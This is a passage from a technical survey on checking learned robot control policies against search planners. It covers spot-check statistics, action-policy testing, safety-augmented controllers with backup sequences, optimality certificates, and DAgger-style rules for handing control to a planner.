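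The policy takes an average of 1/p divergent actions by the first catch, or 100 in this example, regardless of how common they are. Raising p therefore reduces the number of divergent actions taken before anyone notices. But it doesn't reduce the computation per catch, because the planner needs an average of 1/q searches for each one, here 10,000, at any sampling rate.

These formulas assume that every check gives the right answer. If the planner's randomness leads the software to flag 1 percent of harmless decisions, engineers will see about 100 false alarms for every real divergence. They can remove many of these false alarms by running a second, longer search on only the flagged decisions. Since about 1 percent of the checks need it, a second search ten times as long adds only about 10 percent to the planning compute.

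### What a run of clean checks shows

Often the checks find nothing. If the true divergence rate is q, the chance that n independent checks all come back clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, n clean checks give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, 300 clean checks show that the rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean checks, which at p = 1 percent means three million actions and 30 million network passes for search.

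The bound applies only to the policy and conditions that the engineers sampled. The count restarts from zero each time they retrain the policy, and clean checks from a quiet August are weak evidence about a crowded January. Checks from the same trip also tend to be similar, so 300 checks from three trips provide less evidence than 300 from separate trips.

A low rate can still be dangerous. If one steering decision in 10,000 causes a collision, a robot making ten decisions a second hits something about every 17 minutes, yet it has a 5 percent chance of passing 30,000 checks. The ward's staff would notice the collisions long before anyone had run that many checks.

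### Rare divergences that cost a lot

The harder case is a fault too rare for the staff to notice quickly. Suppose the robot has two faults. In one decision in 100, it steers slightly wide and loses 0.01 points, which is 0.6 seconds. In one decision in 100,000, it drives into an occupied doorway and loses 20 points for the collision. The common fault loses an average of 0.0001 points per decision and the rare one loses 0.0002, so the rare fault accounts for two-thirds of the total loss.

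In 10,000 random checks, engineers would find the steering fault about 100 times. They would have a 90 percent chance of never seeing the doorway fault, in which case their estimate of the loss would be about a third of the true figure. They could not detect this error from the data, because the 100 small regrets would give a narrow margin of error around the wrong number. To estimate the doorway fault's rate to within about 10 percent, they would need to see it roughly 100 times, which takes ten million checks.

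Engineers can do better by checking risky states more often. If they check a state s with probability p(s), they can still estimate the average regret over all N decisions, by dividing each measured regret by the probability of that check:

average regret ≈ (1/N) × Σ regret(s) / p(s), summed over the checked decisions

A decision with a 1 in 200 chance of being checked thus counts 200 times if the software checks it. This weighting corrects for the uneven sampling as long as every state has some chance of being checked. For a fixed number of searches that each take the same amount of computation, the estimate is most precise when p(s) is proportional to the typical size of the regret in states like s. Nobody knows that size beforehand, so engineers must guess it from signs such as how close people are or how much a wrong action could lose, which Bastani and colleagues used for their decision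 trees.

Suppose that the robot makes 1 percent of its decisions near people, and that these include 90 percent of its doorway faults. The engineers still check 1 percent of all decisions, but use half of those checks on decisions near people. They now check 50 percent of decisions near people and about 0.5 percent of the rest. The chance of catching a given doorway fault rises from 1 percent to 45 percent, and the average wait for the first catch falls from ten million actions to about 222,000.

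If the guess is wrong and every doorway fault happens in the other group, the wait doubles to about 20 million actions. That is a small loss compared with a possible 45-fold gain, but it is small only because the engineers kept checking the states they thought were safe; if they had made every check near people, they would never have found the fault.

### What a search costs in 2026

One way to make all of these schemes more practical is to shorten the search. The budgets that Li and colleagues certified averaged 30 percent of the full search. Cutting c by the same proportion, from 1,000 to 300, reduces the average compute for 1 percent checking from 11 passes per action to 4.

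Another option is to train a network to do the planning, as Sommer and Schilling (2026) did with RP1 in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. RP1 starts with an empty plan and uses the world model to predict where the plan leads. A learned value estimate scores the result, and the network receives the score and its gradient, which indicates how changing each action would change the score. The network revises the plan eight times, so RP1 uses nine *rollouts*, or predictions of where a whole plan leads, including the first evaluation.

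Sommer and Schilling compared it with five other planners. In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube to a goal position, and all six planners used the same world model and a learned value estimate. An arm that did nothing succeeded in 56 percent of episodes, because many cubes began close enough to the goal.

| Planner | Rollouts per decision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method (repeated sampling) | 9,000 | 80.0% |
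| MPPI (weighted sampling) | 9,000 | 67.0% |
| Adam (gradient descent) | 3,000 | 77.3% |
| DMPO (partly learned) | 256 | 66.0% |
| L2O-MPC (learned by imitation) | 256 | 64.0% |
| RP1 | 9 | 92.7% |

RP1 used a thousandth of the rollouts of the strongest competing planner, the cross-entropy method, but was only 13 times faster. A graphics processor can run hundreds of the cross-entropy method's candidate plans in parallel, while RP1's revisions have to run one after another. When 50 planners shared a processor, RP1 was 67 times faster. Spot checks that only record their results can run in large batches, so the 67-fold speedup is the relevant one. If a cross-entropy search takes as much computing time as 1,000 passes of the policy, an RP1 search in a batch of 50 takes as much as about 15 passes. Checking 1 percent of actions would then add about 15 percent to the policy's computing time with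 RP1, compared with 1,000 percent with the cross-entropy method.

Each of these plans covers 25 basic actions. In normal use the robot carries out the whole plan, so the computation is spread over all 25. A spot check requires computing a complete plan to judge one action, because once the policy departs from the plan, its later actions start from different states.

When RP1 checks a policy that learned from another planner, the two may disagree because the policy has drifted or because RP1 plans differently from the source planner. RP1 also learned to exploit mistakes in its world model. In some failed episodes, the model had predicted that a grasp that missed the cube would still pick it up. After Sommer and Schilling trained the model further on data that included such failures, success rose from 92.7 to 95.0 percent, but they say the problem remains. A reasonable compromise is to screen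 decisions with the fast planner and run the source planner on those it flags, along with a small random sample of the rest.

### Testing a policy before deployment

Engineers can look for a robot's mistakes before it runs into trouble by putting its policy in thousands of simulated states and searching for better courses of action. Researchers in automated planning call this *action-policy testing*. The field is young. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 papers on testing and verifying neural policies, more than half of them from 2022 or early 2023.

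Earlier tests looked for situations in which a policy failed. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, pointed out that the policy isn't to blame if no policy could have succeeded. They defined a state s as a *bug* if a better course of action exists from there:

|V^π(s) − V\*(s)| > 0

V^π(s) is the result the policy gets from s, and V\*(s) is the best possible result. The measure can be cost or whether the agent reaches its goal.

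The definition covers everything the policy does from s onward, so a state can be a bug even if the policy's next action is fine. Steinmetz and colleagues didn't judge actions one at a time because a policy can have zero regret at every step and still never reach its goal, like the chess program that could keep switching between winning plans.

Confirming a bug is as hard as planning, because it requires knowing whether a better result is possible. Steinmetz and colleagues asked whether rough estimates of V\* could replace a full search. They considered *optimistic bounds*, which are at least as good as the best possible result, and *pessimistic bounds*, which some course of action is certain to match or beat. They proved that such bounds can confirm a bug only when a pessimistic bound is better than the policy's own result, so optimistic bounds don't help. Similarly, a spot check confirms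 a bug only if the planner finds a better result. If the planner runs out of time first, the policy may still be wrong.

Testers therefore use *oracles*, procedures that can confirm some bugs but not all. One oracle in the study, Lookahead, searches two actions deep and then lets the policy finish from each state it reaches. If any resulting plan costs less than the policy's original plan, the starting state is a bug. Another, Aras, tries to improve the policy's complete plan. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, Lookahead found a lower-cost plan in 49.0 percent of the test states that the policy solved, and Aras in 20.1 percent. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, Lookahead found one in 15.2 percent and Aras in 90.1 percent. The Gripper policy reached its goal from every test state, so checking only for success would have revealed no bugs.

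The choice of test states matters as much as the oracle. Steinmetz and colleagues generated them with short random walks, then tried favouring actions that led to states where the policy needed a long plan. In Blocksworld, this raised the share of test states in which the policy failed to reach a reachable goal from 8.5 to 64.4 percent. The higher figure is not an estimate of how often the policy fails in use, because the testers picked states where they expected it to do badly. For each problem, they allowed up to five hours to generate 200 states and ten hours to run the oracles, partly because their networks took at least 0.2 seconds to choose an action.

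Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, tried more refined ways to find risky states. One compares the length of each stretch of the policy's route with an estimate of the shortest distance between its ends, and favours states where the route seems to contain a large detour. Compared with unweighted walks, this raised the share of test states that the oracle confirmed as bugs from 35.9 to 51.8 percent in Beluga, a problem based on unloading aircraft parts, but lowered it from 11.3 to 5.2 percent in Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles.

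Poor distance estimates may explain some failures of this kind. A related method favours states from which the policy doesn't seem to get steadily closer to its goal. On the Floortile problems where Eisenhut and colleagues could compute exact distances, this method raised the share of confirmed bugs from 8.5 to 31.4 percent. With estimated distances, the share fell to 3.9 percent.

### Oracles that don't need a search

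If a task gets easier, a good policy should do at least as well as before. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) builds a test oracle on this idea. Suppose the policy completes a task from state s at a cost of 5, and the best plan from state t is known to be at least 2 cheaper than the best plan from s. The best cost from t is then at most 3, so if the policy's cost from t is 4, t is a bug. The comparison supplies the pessimistic bound that Steinmetz and colleagues' proof requires, even though the oracle hasn't found the better plan.

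*Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, includes an example with Cart Pole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The testers looked for starting positions that the policy could handle, then made them easier by setting the pole closer to upright. The policy failed the easier version in more than 100 cases.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, applied similar comparisons to agents in simulated homes. Adding an intermediate stop should never shorten the best route, but one agent took 367 steps to find a toilet without the stop and only 113 with it. Across four agents, an average of 31.9 percent of tests exposed a plan that was longer than necessary.

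These comparisons need only extra runs of the policy, but they miss any mistake the policy makes consistently. An agent that wasted 250 steps both with and without the stop would pass, and so would a hospital robot that always went past the patients' bedrooms.

### Differential testing against search

*Differential testing* gives the same task to two systems and investigates when their results differ. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) used a search planner as the second system. Their tool, AIProbe, varies features of an environment, such as the size of a grid or the positions of obstacles. It divides each feature's range into equal intervals and samples from all of them, so that the tests don't cluster around typical values. Each run produced 10,000 combinations of environment and task.

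The planner can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's model or reward. It tries action sequences in the simulator, estimates how far each result is from the goal, and backtracks from unsafe states. If it completes a task that the agent fails, AIProbe records an *agent error*. If it can't find a solution, AIProbe records an *environment error*, meaning the task appears impossible.

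In Cooperative Navigation, three agents have to reach three landmarks without colliding. The planner solved about 9,939 of the 10,000 tasks. Mehta and colleagues ran the original policy on those tasks, as well as versions with deliberate defects:

| Version of the policy | Failures on solvable tasks |
|---|---|
| Original | 98 |
| Cannot observe the other agents' positions | 4,688 |
| No penalty for collisions | 3,373 |
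| Both defects | 8,998 |

The planner also helps distinguish an agent's mistakes from tasks that may be impossible. This is clearest in Lava, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The undamaged agent failed about 6,815 of the 10,000 tasks, but the search found no solution to any of those, and the agent completed the other 3,185. Without a planner for comparison, engineers might have retrained an agent that had made no mistakes.

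The method works only where the search can finish. In the game Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. Mehta and colleagues could not use the method for a walking robot, because the same actions did not always produce the same result in the robot's simulator. They also compared only whether the agent and the planner completed each task, so an agent that finished by a slow route would pass, and a failure wouldn't show which decision caused it.

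Where search is too slow, a second network can replace the planner. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a *challenger* on recordings of the tested policy's behaviour, including its failures. They ran the challenger and the policy from the same starting states and recorded a bug whenever the challenger earned more reward. In two hours of testing per run, they found an average of 2,518 bugs in each of five control tasks.

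The challenger doesn't have to be the better policy overall. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, it scored slightly worse than the tested policy on average but did better from 5,450 of the starting states that the testers tried. That number fell to 2,238 when the testers did not favor states similar to those where the challenger had already won. He and colleagues counted any advantage in these totals, however small. The challenger learns only from what the tested policy has done, so it is unlikely to discover a good action that the policy never tries.

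He et al. then retrained the tested policies on the runs in which the challenger had won. For a simulated two-legged walker, failures on starting states already known to be dangerous fell from about 252 to 6, but a fresh search found 105 failures. Engineers therefore need new test states after a repair, because the old ones make the policy look much safer than it is.

### Searching back from a failure

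After a failure, engineers know which run to examine and can look for the decision that caused it. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this. It defines a state as *safe* if some policy can guarantee that the agent avoids danger from there, and a *fault* as a decision that takes the agent from a safe state to one that may not be safe. If a car hits a wall, for example, the fault was accelerating toward it, while a turn the car made 27 steps earlier may have been harmless.

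The program starts at the end of the failed run and works backward, checking whether each state was safe and reusing earlier results. It found at least one fault in 86 percent of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. Some runs may contain no fault because the agent was already in danger when the run began.

These checks take much less computation than tests for the best possible plan, and for most states the program reached an answer in a fraction of a second. To show that a state is safe, the program only has to find some way to stay out of danger, which can include going in circles, so the method won't detect decisions that only waste time.

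A four-minute trip by the hospital robot contains 2,400 steering decisions, so checking every one takes 2,400 searches. If the world model is deterministic, engineers need only 12 searches to find the first state with no safe course of action. Once no safe course remains, none can reappear later in the run, so they can test the middle state, discard half of the run and repeat. If the model includes chance, a random event may make a safe course available again, so they have to check more states.

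The table compares the schemes for the doorway fault, which occurs once in 100,000 decisions.

| Scheme | Searches to find the fault | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | About 100,000 | Most faults this rare, with a realistic budget |
| Risk-weighted checks | About 2,200 if the risk estimate is good, 198,000 if it is wrong | Faults in states that look safe |
| Search back from a failure | 12 to 2,400 | Harm that nobody reports |

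Searching back uses by far the fewest resources, but it can begin only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. It also depends on people recognising the harm, and staff who will report a collision may never report that the robot has started passing the bedrooms at night.

For a hospital robot, engineers should therefore do most of the searching in the simulator, where a collision does no harm. After deployment, they can use most of the checks on decisions near people and choose the rest at random from all other decisions. The random checks will rarely catch a serious fault, but they can reveal problems in places the engineers wrongly thought were safe. When staff report a near miss, the engineers can trace it to the faulty decision and check similar states more often.

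## Checking a proposed plan without solving the planning problem again

A spot check is slow because the planner has to search for a good action of its own. Engineers can avoid that search by checking only whether the policy's proposed action is acceptable. Finding the best route can mean comparing many routes, but checking one proposed route takes a single simulation. That can be fast enough to check every decision before the robot acts.

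For this kind of check, the policy has to propose more than its next action. For example, speeding up may be harmless now but leave the robot going too fast for the next corner. The network therefore outputs a short sequence of actions in a single pass. It is still a reactive policy because it doesn't predict results or compare options.

### Keeping a safe sequence in reserve

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, developed such a check for networks that imitate model-predictive control, in which a planner solves a new short-horizon problem at every step. Their controller always holds a *backup sequence* that it has already found to be safe. Each step runs as follows:

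1. The network reads the current state and proposes a sequence of inputs, such as motor commands.
2. The controller simulates the sequence once. Every predicted state has to satisfy the constraints, and the last one has to lie in the *terminal set*, a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. If the proposal passes, the controller compares its predicted cost with that of the backup and chooses the cheaper sequence. If the proposal fails, the controller chooses the backup.
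4. The controller carries out the first input of the chosen sequence.
5. It removes that input, moves the others forward by one step and adds an input from the simple controller at the end. This gives the backup for the next step.

For the hospital robot, the terminal set could be all states in which it is standing still in a clear part of the corridor, and the simple controller could keep the brakes on. Suppose the backup is "slow down, turn, stop" and the network proposes a path that clips a laundry cart. The robot slows down instead, and its new backup is "turn, stop, stay stopped". If every later proposal fails too, the robot turns, stops and waits.

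The method relies on three assumptions. The model must accurately predict the state each action leads to. The system needs a safe sequence at the start, which is easy to construct if the robot begins at rest. The simple controller must keep the system inside the terminal set without breaking a constraint, and each of its steps must reduce the estimated remaining cost by at least the cost of that step.

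Under these assumptions, Hose and colleagues prove that the system never breaks a constraint and that it converges to its target. The constraint guarantee follows by induction. If the chosen sequence is safe, the next backup is safe too, because it passes through states the controller has already checked and then takes one more step inside the terminal set.

For the second part, let V(t) be the predicted cost of the sequence chosen at time t, and let ℓ(t) be the cost of the step the system then takes. The proof shows that

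V(t + 1) ≤ V(t) − ℓ(t)

The new backup already satisfies this inequality, and the controller replaces it only with a plan that has a lower cost. Since V can't fall below zero, the step costs sum to at most V(0), so they must shrink toward zero. Any state away from the target has a positive cost, so the system must approach the target.

The proof does not depend on how good the network is. If the network were useless, the controller would follow its starting sequence and then the simple controller, which is safe but probably slow.

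### Speed and rejections

Hose and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor and on a quadcopter flying near a wall. The networks had learned from 0.9 million and 9.6 million planner solutions.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Network and check, per step | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Full planning, per step (mean) | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
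| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the backup | 48.8% | 8.16% |

For the quadcopter, the network takes 0.065 ms and the simulation 0.146 ms, so a checked action takes about 3.2 times as long as an unchecked one. Running the planner at every step would take about 24,500 times as long, partly because the planner solved each problem from scratch instead of starting from its previous solution.

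In one run, the quadcopter's network proposed safe sequences for the first 0.6 seconds. Without the check, the quadcopter hit the wall 0.3 seconds later. With the check, the controller used the backup for three steps and the quadcopter avoided the wall.

The share of steps that use the backup is a poor measure of danger. In the reactor, 99.9 percent of rejected proposals scored worse than the backup on the control objective, and only 0.2 percent broke a constraint on the state (a proposal can fail for more than one reason). In a third test, with a chain of connected masses, the network alone stayed safe in 98.9 percent of runs, yet the controller used the backup in 98.9 percent of steps. Nearly all of the rejected proposals in that test ended outside the terminal set.

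Engineers can reduce rejections by training the network on a more cautious planner, as Hose and colleagues did. If the planner keeps a margin from every constraint, the network can make small copying errors and still propose a safe sequence. The margin makes the planner's choices easier to copy but somewhat reduces its performance.

In *Towards Safe Learning-Based Non-Linear Model Predictive Control through Recurrent Neural Network Modeling*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) kept the same check but replaced the earlier network, which output the whole sequence of inputs at once. Their network produces one input at a time, carries a memory from each input to the next, and has about half as many parameters.

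On the quadcopter, the share of proposals that passed the safety test rose from 72 to 83.6 percent, and the share of runs in which the network alone stayed safe rose from 84.8 to 89.1 percent. With a tenth of the planner's examples, the new network stayed safe in 82.8 percent of runs, close to the earlier network's result with all of them.

Even so, the controller used the backup at least once in 78.8 percent of the new network's runs. This figure counts runs, so it isn't comparable with the 8.16 percent of steps in the table. When the controller used the backup, the proposal had missed the terminal set 98.5 percent of the time and broken a state constraint only 9.2 percent of the time.

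A simulated car with obstacles was harder. The new network alone stayed safe in only 58.7 percent of runs, and the controller used the backup in 95.6 percent. None of the rejected proposals hit an obstacle within the 0.4 seconds they covered, but most missed the terminal set. A car can avoid every obstacle for 0.4 seconds and still be going too fast to avoid the next one, so checking only for collisions within the plan would not be enough. Clement and colleagues suggest training future networks to reach the terminal set, since a network that only copies the planner's inputs gets no direct signal about whether its plans end there.

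### Ranking proposals in a learned world model

Hose and colleagues had equations for their reactor and quadcopter. *LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, August 2026) instead checked proposals with a learned world model that works from camera images. The model, whose weights stayed fixed throughout, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after an action.

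LeFlow generates 64 possible paths from the current compressed state to the goal. A second network infers the actions that would produce each path. The world model then predicts where those actions lead, and LeFlow carries out the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal. This prediction matters because every generated path is constructed to end at the goal, even if no actions could produce it.

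To measure what the ranking contributes, Huang and colleagues also ran LeFlow with only the first path it generated. Compared with that version, ranking all 64 paths raised the success rate from 77.0 to 87.5 percent in a task where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and from 94.0 to 96.5 percent in Push-T.

Across four tasks, LeFlow succeeded in 87 to 100 percent of episodes. A cross-entropy search with the same world model succeeded in 68 to 89 percent and took 4.5 to 14.4 times as long. LeFlow learned from recorded episodes, not from the search's choices, so disagreement with the search would be a poor measure of LeFlow's quality.

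LeFlow always carries out its best proposal, even if that proposal is bad. If all 64 sequences drove the hospital robot into a cart, the robot would follow whichever ended closest to the goal. Engineers could add a constraint test and a backup sequence, but the guarantee would depend on the learned model's accuracy. LeFlow also plans over a short, fixed horizon, because prediction errors build up over longer ones.

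### Bounding the distance from the best plan

An *optimality certificate* limits how much worse a proposed plan can be than the best plan, without finding the best plan. It uses a *lower bound*, a number that the best plan's score can't be below. Lower scores are better, so if a proposal scores 10 points and the lower bound is 9, the proposal is at most 1 point worse than the best plan. Comparing the proposal with a backup, or with 63 other proposals, doesn't show how far it is from the best plan.

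One way to get a lower bound is to replace a rule with a price. Suppose the robot must move at least 1 metre sideways to clear a cart, and moving x metres costs x² points. The best move is 1 metre, at a cost of 1 point. Now drop the rule, charge λ points for each metre the robot falls short, and refund λ points for each extra metre. The new cost is

x² + λ(1 − x)

A move that obeys the original rule never costs more under this formula, because 1 − x is zero or negative. The lowest new cost over all moves therefore can't be above the best cost under the rule. That lowest value occurs at x = λ/2 and equals

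g(λ) = λ − λ²/4

The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier λ that gives the highest lower bound. Here the solution is λ = 2, which gives a bound of exactly 1.

Suppose the policy proposes moving 1.1 metres, at a cost of 1.21 points, and a second network predicts a price of λ = 1.6. The lower bound is 1.6 − 0.64 = 0.96, so the proposal is at most 0.25 points worse than the best move. The true difference is 0.21. A worse prediction of λ = 1 lowers the bound to 0.75 and raises the limit to 0.46. The certificate is valid for any price that isn't negative, though a worse prediction makes it less precise.

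Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019), in *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks*, trained one network to propose control inputs and another to predict the planning problem's dual variables, which give a lower bound on the optimal objective value if none is negative. At every step, their controller checks that the inputs satisfy the constraints and that no dual variable is negative. It then subtracts the lower bound from the proposal's objective value. If both checks pass and the difference is within a chosen limit, the controller applies the first input. Otherwise it switches to a backup controller, which can be a cautious simple rule or the full planner.

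The certificate also limits the regret of the first action. The planner could always follow the first action with the rest of the proposed sequence, so the best plan that starts with that action costs no more than the proposal. An optimistic lower bound like this one can't confirm a bug, but it can show that a decision is close enough to the best one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a controller that keeps a car stable, using a million random situations. On average, the proposals were 0.0034 worse than the best plan, while the certificates' upper bound on that gap was 0.053, about 16 times as large. The certificate exceeded their limit of 4 in about ten situations. These were all false alarms, since no proposal was more than 2.08 worse than the best plan.

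On a laptop, the networks took an average of 0.029 ms, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 ms for two leading solvers. In a 12-second lane change with a real car, the controller never needed its backup.

The method requires a *convex* problem, in which a blend of two allowed plans is also allowed and costs no more than the same blend of their costs. Steering around a cart isn't convex, because a plan halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right hits the cart. In such problems, the method's best lower bound can be below the true optimum, and calculating any lower bound may be as hard as planning.

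A convex approximation can still give a valid lower bound if its minimum is never higher than the original problem's. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes neural networks that find such bounds for power flow in electricity grids. The network predicts some of the dual variables, and a final layer computes the rest so that the result always satisfies the constraints of the dual problem.

*Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) also uses a network whose design guarantees valid bounds, for problems in probabilistic modelling. The paper argues that a learned bound is useless for ruling out options if it is occasionally wrong. A monitor similarly needs valid bounds, since a false lower bound could make a bad plan look nearly optimal.

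### What a passed check leaves open

In the method of Hose and colleagues, a proposal that passes satisfies the written constraints and has a penalty no higher than the backup's, according to the model. The planner might still have chosen a much better plan. For example, during visiting hours, the hospital robot's penalty is 10 points for the left corridor and 7 for the right. If the backup goes left, another 10-point plan that goes left passes despite a regret of 3. The backup usually comes from one of the policy's own earlier proposals, so a policy that has drifted toward the left corridor also lowers the standard for its next proposal.

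A certificate with a limit below 3 points would reject that plan, because no valid lower bound can be above 7. Without a certificate, engineers still need spot checks against the planner to measure drift. The rejection rate can't replace these checks, because it also depends on how good the backup is and how hard the terminal set is to reach.

The safety guarantee doesn't cover errors in the model, such as a wrong prediction of where a visitor will step next. Hose and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

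The safety check and the certificate cover only the constraints that someone wrote down. A plan that takes the robot past the patients' bedrooms at night can pass both as easily as a plan for the quiet route. Engineers could add a constraint that closes the bedroom corridor at night, but someone would first have to notice the problem, and they have no reason to look for it while the robot passes every check.

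## Handing control back to the planner

A backup sequence keeps a robot from harm, but it doesn't help the robot choose well. If the policy may be choosing badly, the software can pass the decision to the planner while the robot is still moving. This escalation runs as a loop:

1. Before each action, a monitor calculates a score for the current state. If the score crosses a threshold, it triggers a takeover.
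2. The planner chooses the next actions.
3. Once a return condition is met, the policy resumes control.

Most systems decide when to hand control back by predicting the disagreement between policy and planner. Measuring it directly would require running the planner, which uses the computation the system is trying to save. The formula for the computation used with spot checks, 1 + pc, still applies, with p as the share of decisions the planner handles and the computation for the prediction added.

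Researchers developed most of these predictors to train robots under a human supervisor. The systems are variants of DAgger, an algorithm that trains a policy on the supervisor's choices in states the policy itself reaches. Their triggers also work with a planner as the supervisor, although a planner doesn't get tired or need time to understand the situation.

### Predicting large disagreements

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced a method called SafeDAgger. Their policy drove a simulated racing car from camera images. It had learned from a rule-based controller that knew the positions of all the cars. A second, smaller network predicted whether

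‖f(s) − a\*(s)‖² > τ

Here f(s) is the policy's steering angle and a\*(s) is the controller's, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The threshold τ was 0.0025, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05. To train the classifier, Zhang and Cho recorded the controller's choices in many states, compared them with the policy's, and labelled each state as above or below the threshold. About a fifth of the initial training examples were above it.

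On three test tracks, the policy drove perfectly as long as the controller took over whenever the classifier predicted a large difference. The controller drove 7.11 percent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 percent in traffic. If a planner needs 1,000 passes per search, the lower rate would mean an average of about 72 passes per action, compared with 1,001 if the planner checked every action.

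Zhang and Cho got similar results when the classifier predicted disagreement one second ahead. This warning gives a slow planner time to finish its search before the robot needs the answer. The classifier also needs retraining when the policy changes, because its labels describe the mistakes of one version. Zhang and Cho retrained it after every policy update.

### Doubt, novelty and risk

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) argues that any single limit on disagreement for all states is too strict in open space and too loose near danger. A steering difference that is harmless in an empty corridor can send the hospital robot into a laundry cart.

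EnsembleDAgger adds a measure called *doubt*. Several networks learn the same task, and doubt is the variance of their actions in a given state. These actions tend to be similar where the networks had many training examples and to differ elsewhere. Under the full rule, the policy acts only if both its doubt and its disagreement with the supervisor are low.

Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, setting each to let the policy act in the same share of states. The limit on uncertainty kept the policy close to its training examples, while the limit on disagreement also let it act in scattered states where it matched the supervisor by chance.

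When the supervisor is a planner, the full rule saves no searches. If doubt is high, the planner has to act, and if doubt is low, the software still needs the planner's action to compare with the policy's. Measuring doubt alone requires only the policy networks. Running ten of them takes ten passes, or 1 percent of a 1,000-pass search.

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to detect unfamiliar states, using only two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce its outputs on the training states. The second network's error is small in familiar states and large in new ones. In one test, the supervisor was a route-finding program that guided a character through a maze. The policy trained with this method reached its goal in 71.7 percent of attempts, compared with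 62.6 percent for EnsembleDAgger and 36.7 percent for simple imitation.

But a familiar state can still be difficult. A robot may have seen a narrow doorway hundreds of times and still clip the frame. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combined novelty, measured as the spread among several policies, with a *risk* score:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

In this formula, Q is the estimated probability that the policy will complete the task after taking action a, discounted so that later success counts for less. The supervisor takes over if either score is too high.

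ThriftyDAgger sets its novelty and risk thresholds from a budget. With a budget of 1 percent, each threshold is the score that only 1 percent of the policy's earlier states exceeded. In a simulated task where a robot arm threads a ring over a cylinder, novelty triggered a takeover in 1.15 percent of steps and risk in 0.79 percent. With a person taking over on request, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials. It succeeded in 18 without the risk score and in 12 without the novelty score, though the three versions also used differently trained policies.

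A budget would suit a fleet of hospital robots that share one planning computer. But engineers should set the thresholds using a version of the policy they have already checked. If the software keeps recalculating them from recent states, the thresholds will rise as the policy drifts, and the number of alarms will hardly change.

### Two thresholds to stop rapid switching

With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth every few moments. At the laundry cart, the planner might steer left for one step and the policy right for the next, so the robot heads straight for the cart. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) prevented this with two thresholds. The supervisor takes over when the predicted disagreement exceeds the higher threshold and hands back control only when the true disagreement falls below the lower one. While the planner is in control, calculating the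 true disagreement takes almost no extra computation, because the search has already produced the planner's action.

Suppose the planner takes over when the steering angles differ by more than 10 degrees. The table compares a system that returns control as soon as the difference is below 10 degrees with one that waits until it is below 4 degrees. For simplicity, we assume that the predictions are correct and that the differences are the same whether the policy or the planner is steering.

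| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (degrees) | 6 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| One threshold | policy | planner | policy | planner | policy | planner | policy | policy | policy |
| Two thresholds | policy | planner | planner | planner | planner | planner | planner | planner | policy |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of control switches from six to two and increases the number of steps on which the planner acts from three to seven. The planner still acts at step 8 because the software needs that step's search to detect that the difference has dropped below 4 degrees.

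Hoque and colleagues tested both systems on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. Over ten trials, SafeDAgger switched control 53 times and succeeded twice, while LazyDAgger switched 21 times and succeeded eight times. SafeDAgger often ended its interventions before the robot was past the difficult part. LazyDAgger's two failures happened because the robot didn't request help when the true disagreement was high.

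The supervisor performed 34 actions over 53 switches with SafeDAgger and 43 actions over 21 switches with LazyDAgger. If each switch takes as long as L actions, the supervisor's total time is 53L + 34 for SafeDAgger and 21L + 43 for LazyDAgger, so LazyDAgger takes less time when L is above 9/32, or about 0.28. L is far higher than that when a person has to walk over to the robot, but it may be lower when a planner runs on the same computer. The argument for two thresholds then depends on their better results, because they also require more searches.

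Biré and colleagues instead used a minimum takeover time, in which the supervisor keeps control until the robot has been in familiar states for a set number of consecutive steps. This led to 368 takeovers on a simulated race track, compared with 3,437 for a version of LazyDAgger, but 708 for a simulated running robot, compared with LazyDAgger's 312.

### Reach-tubes and blended actions

Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, replaced the learned classifier with a *reach-tube*, a region that contains the states the supervisor is likely to visit at each moment of a task. They calculated it from the supervisor's runs before training began, and the calculation took between ten minutes and three hours. The supervisor takes over when the robot is too far from the centre of the tube and hands back control when the robot is closer to the centre.

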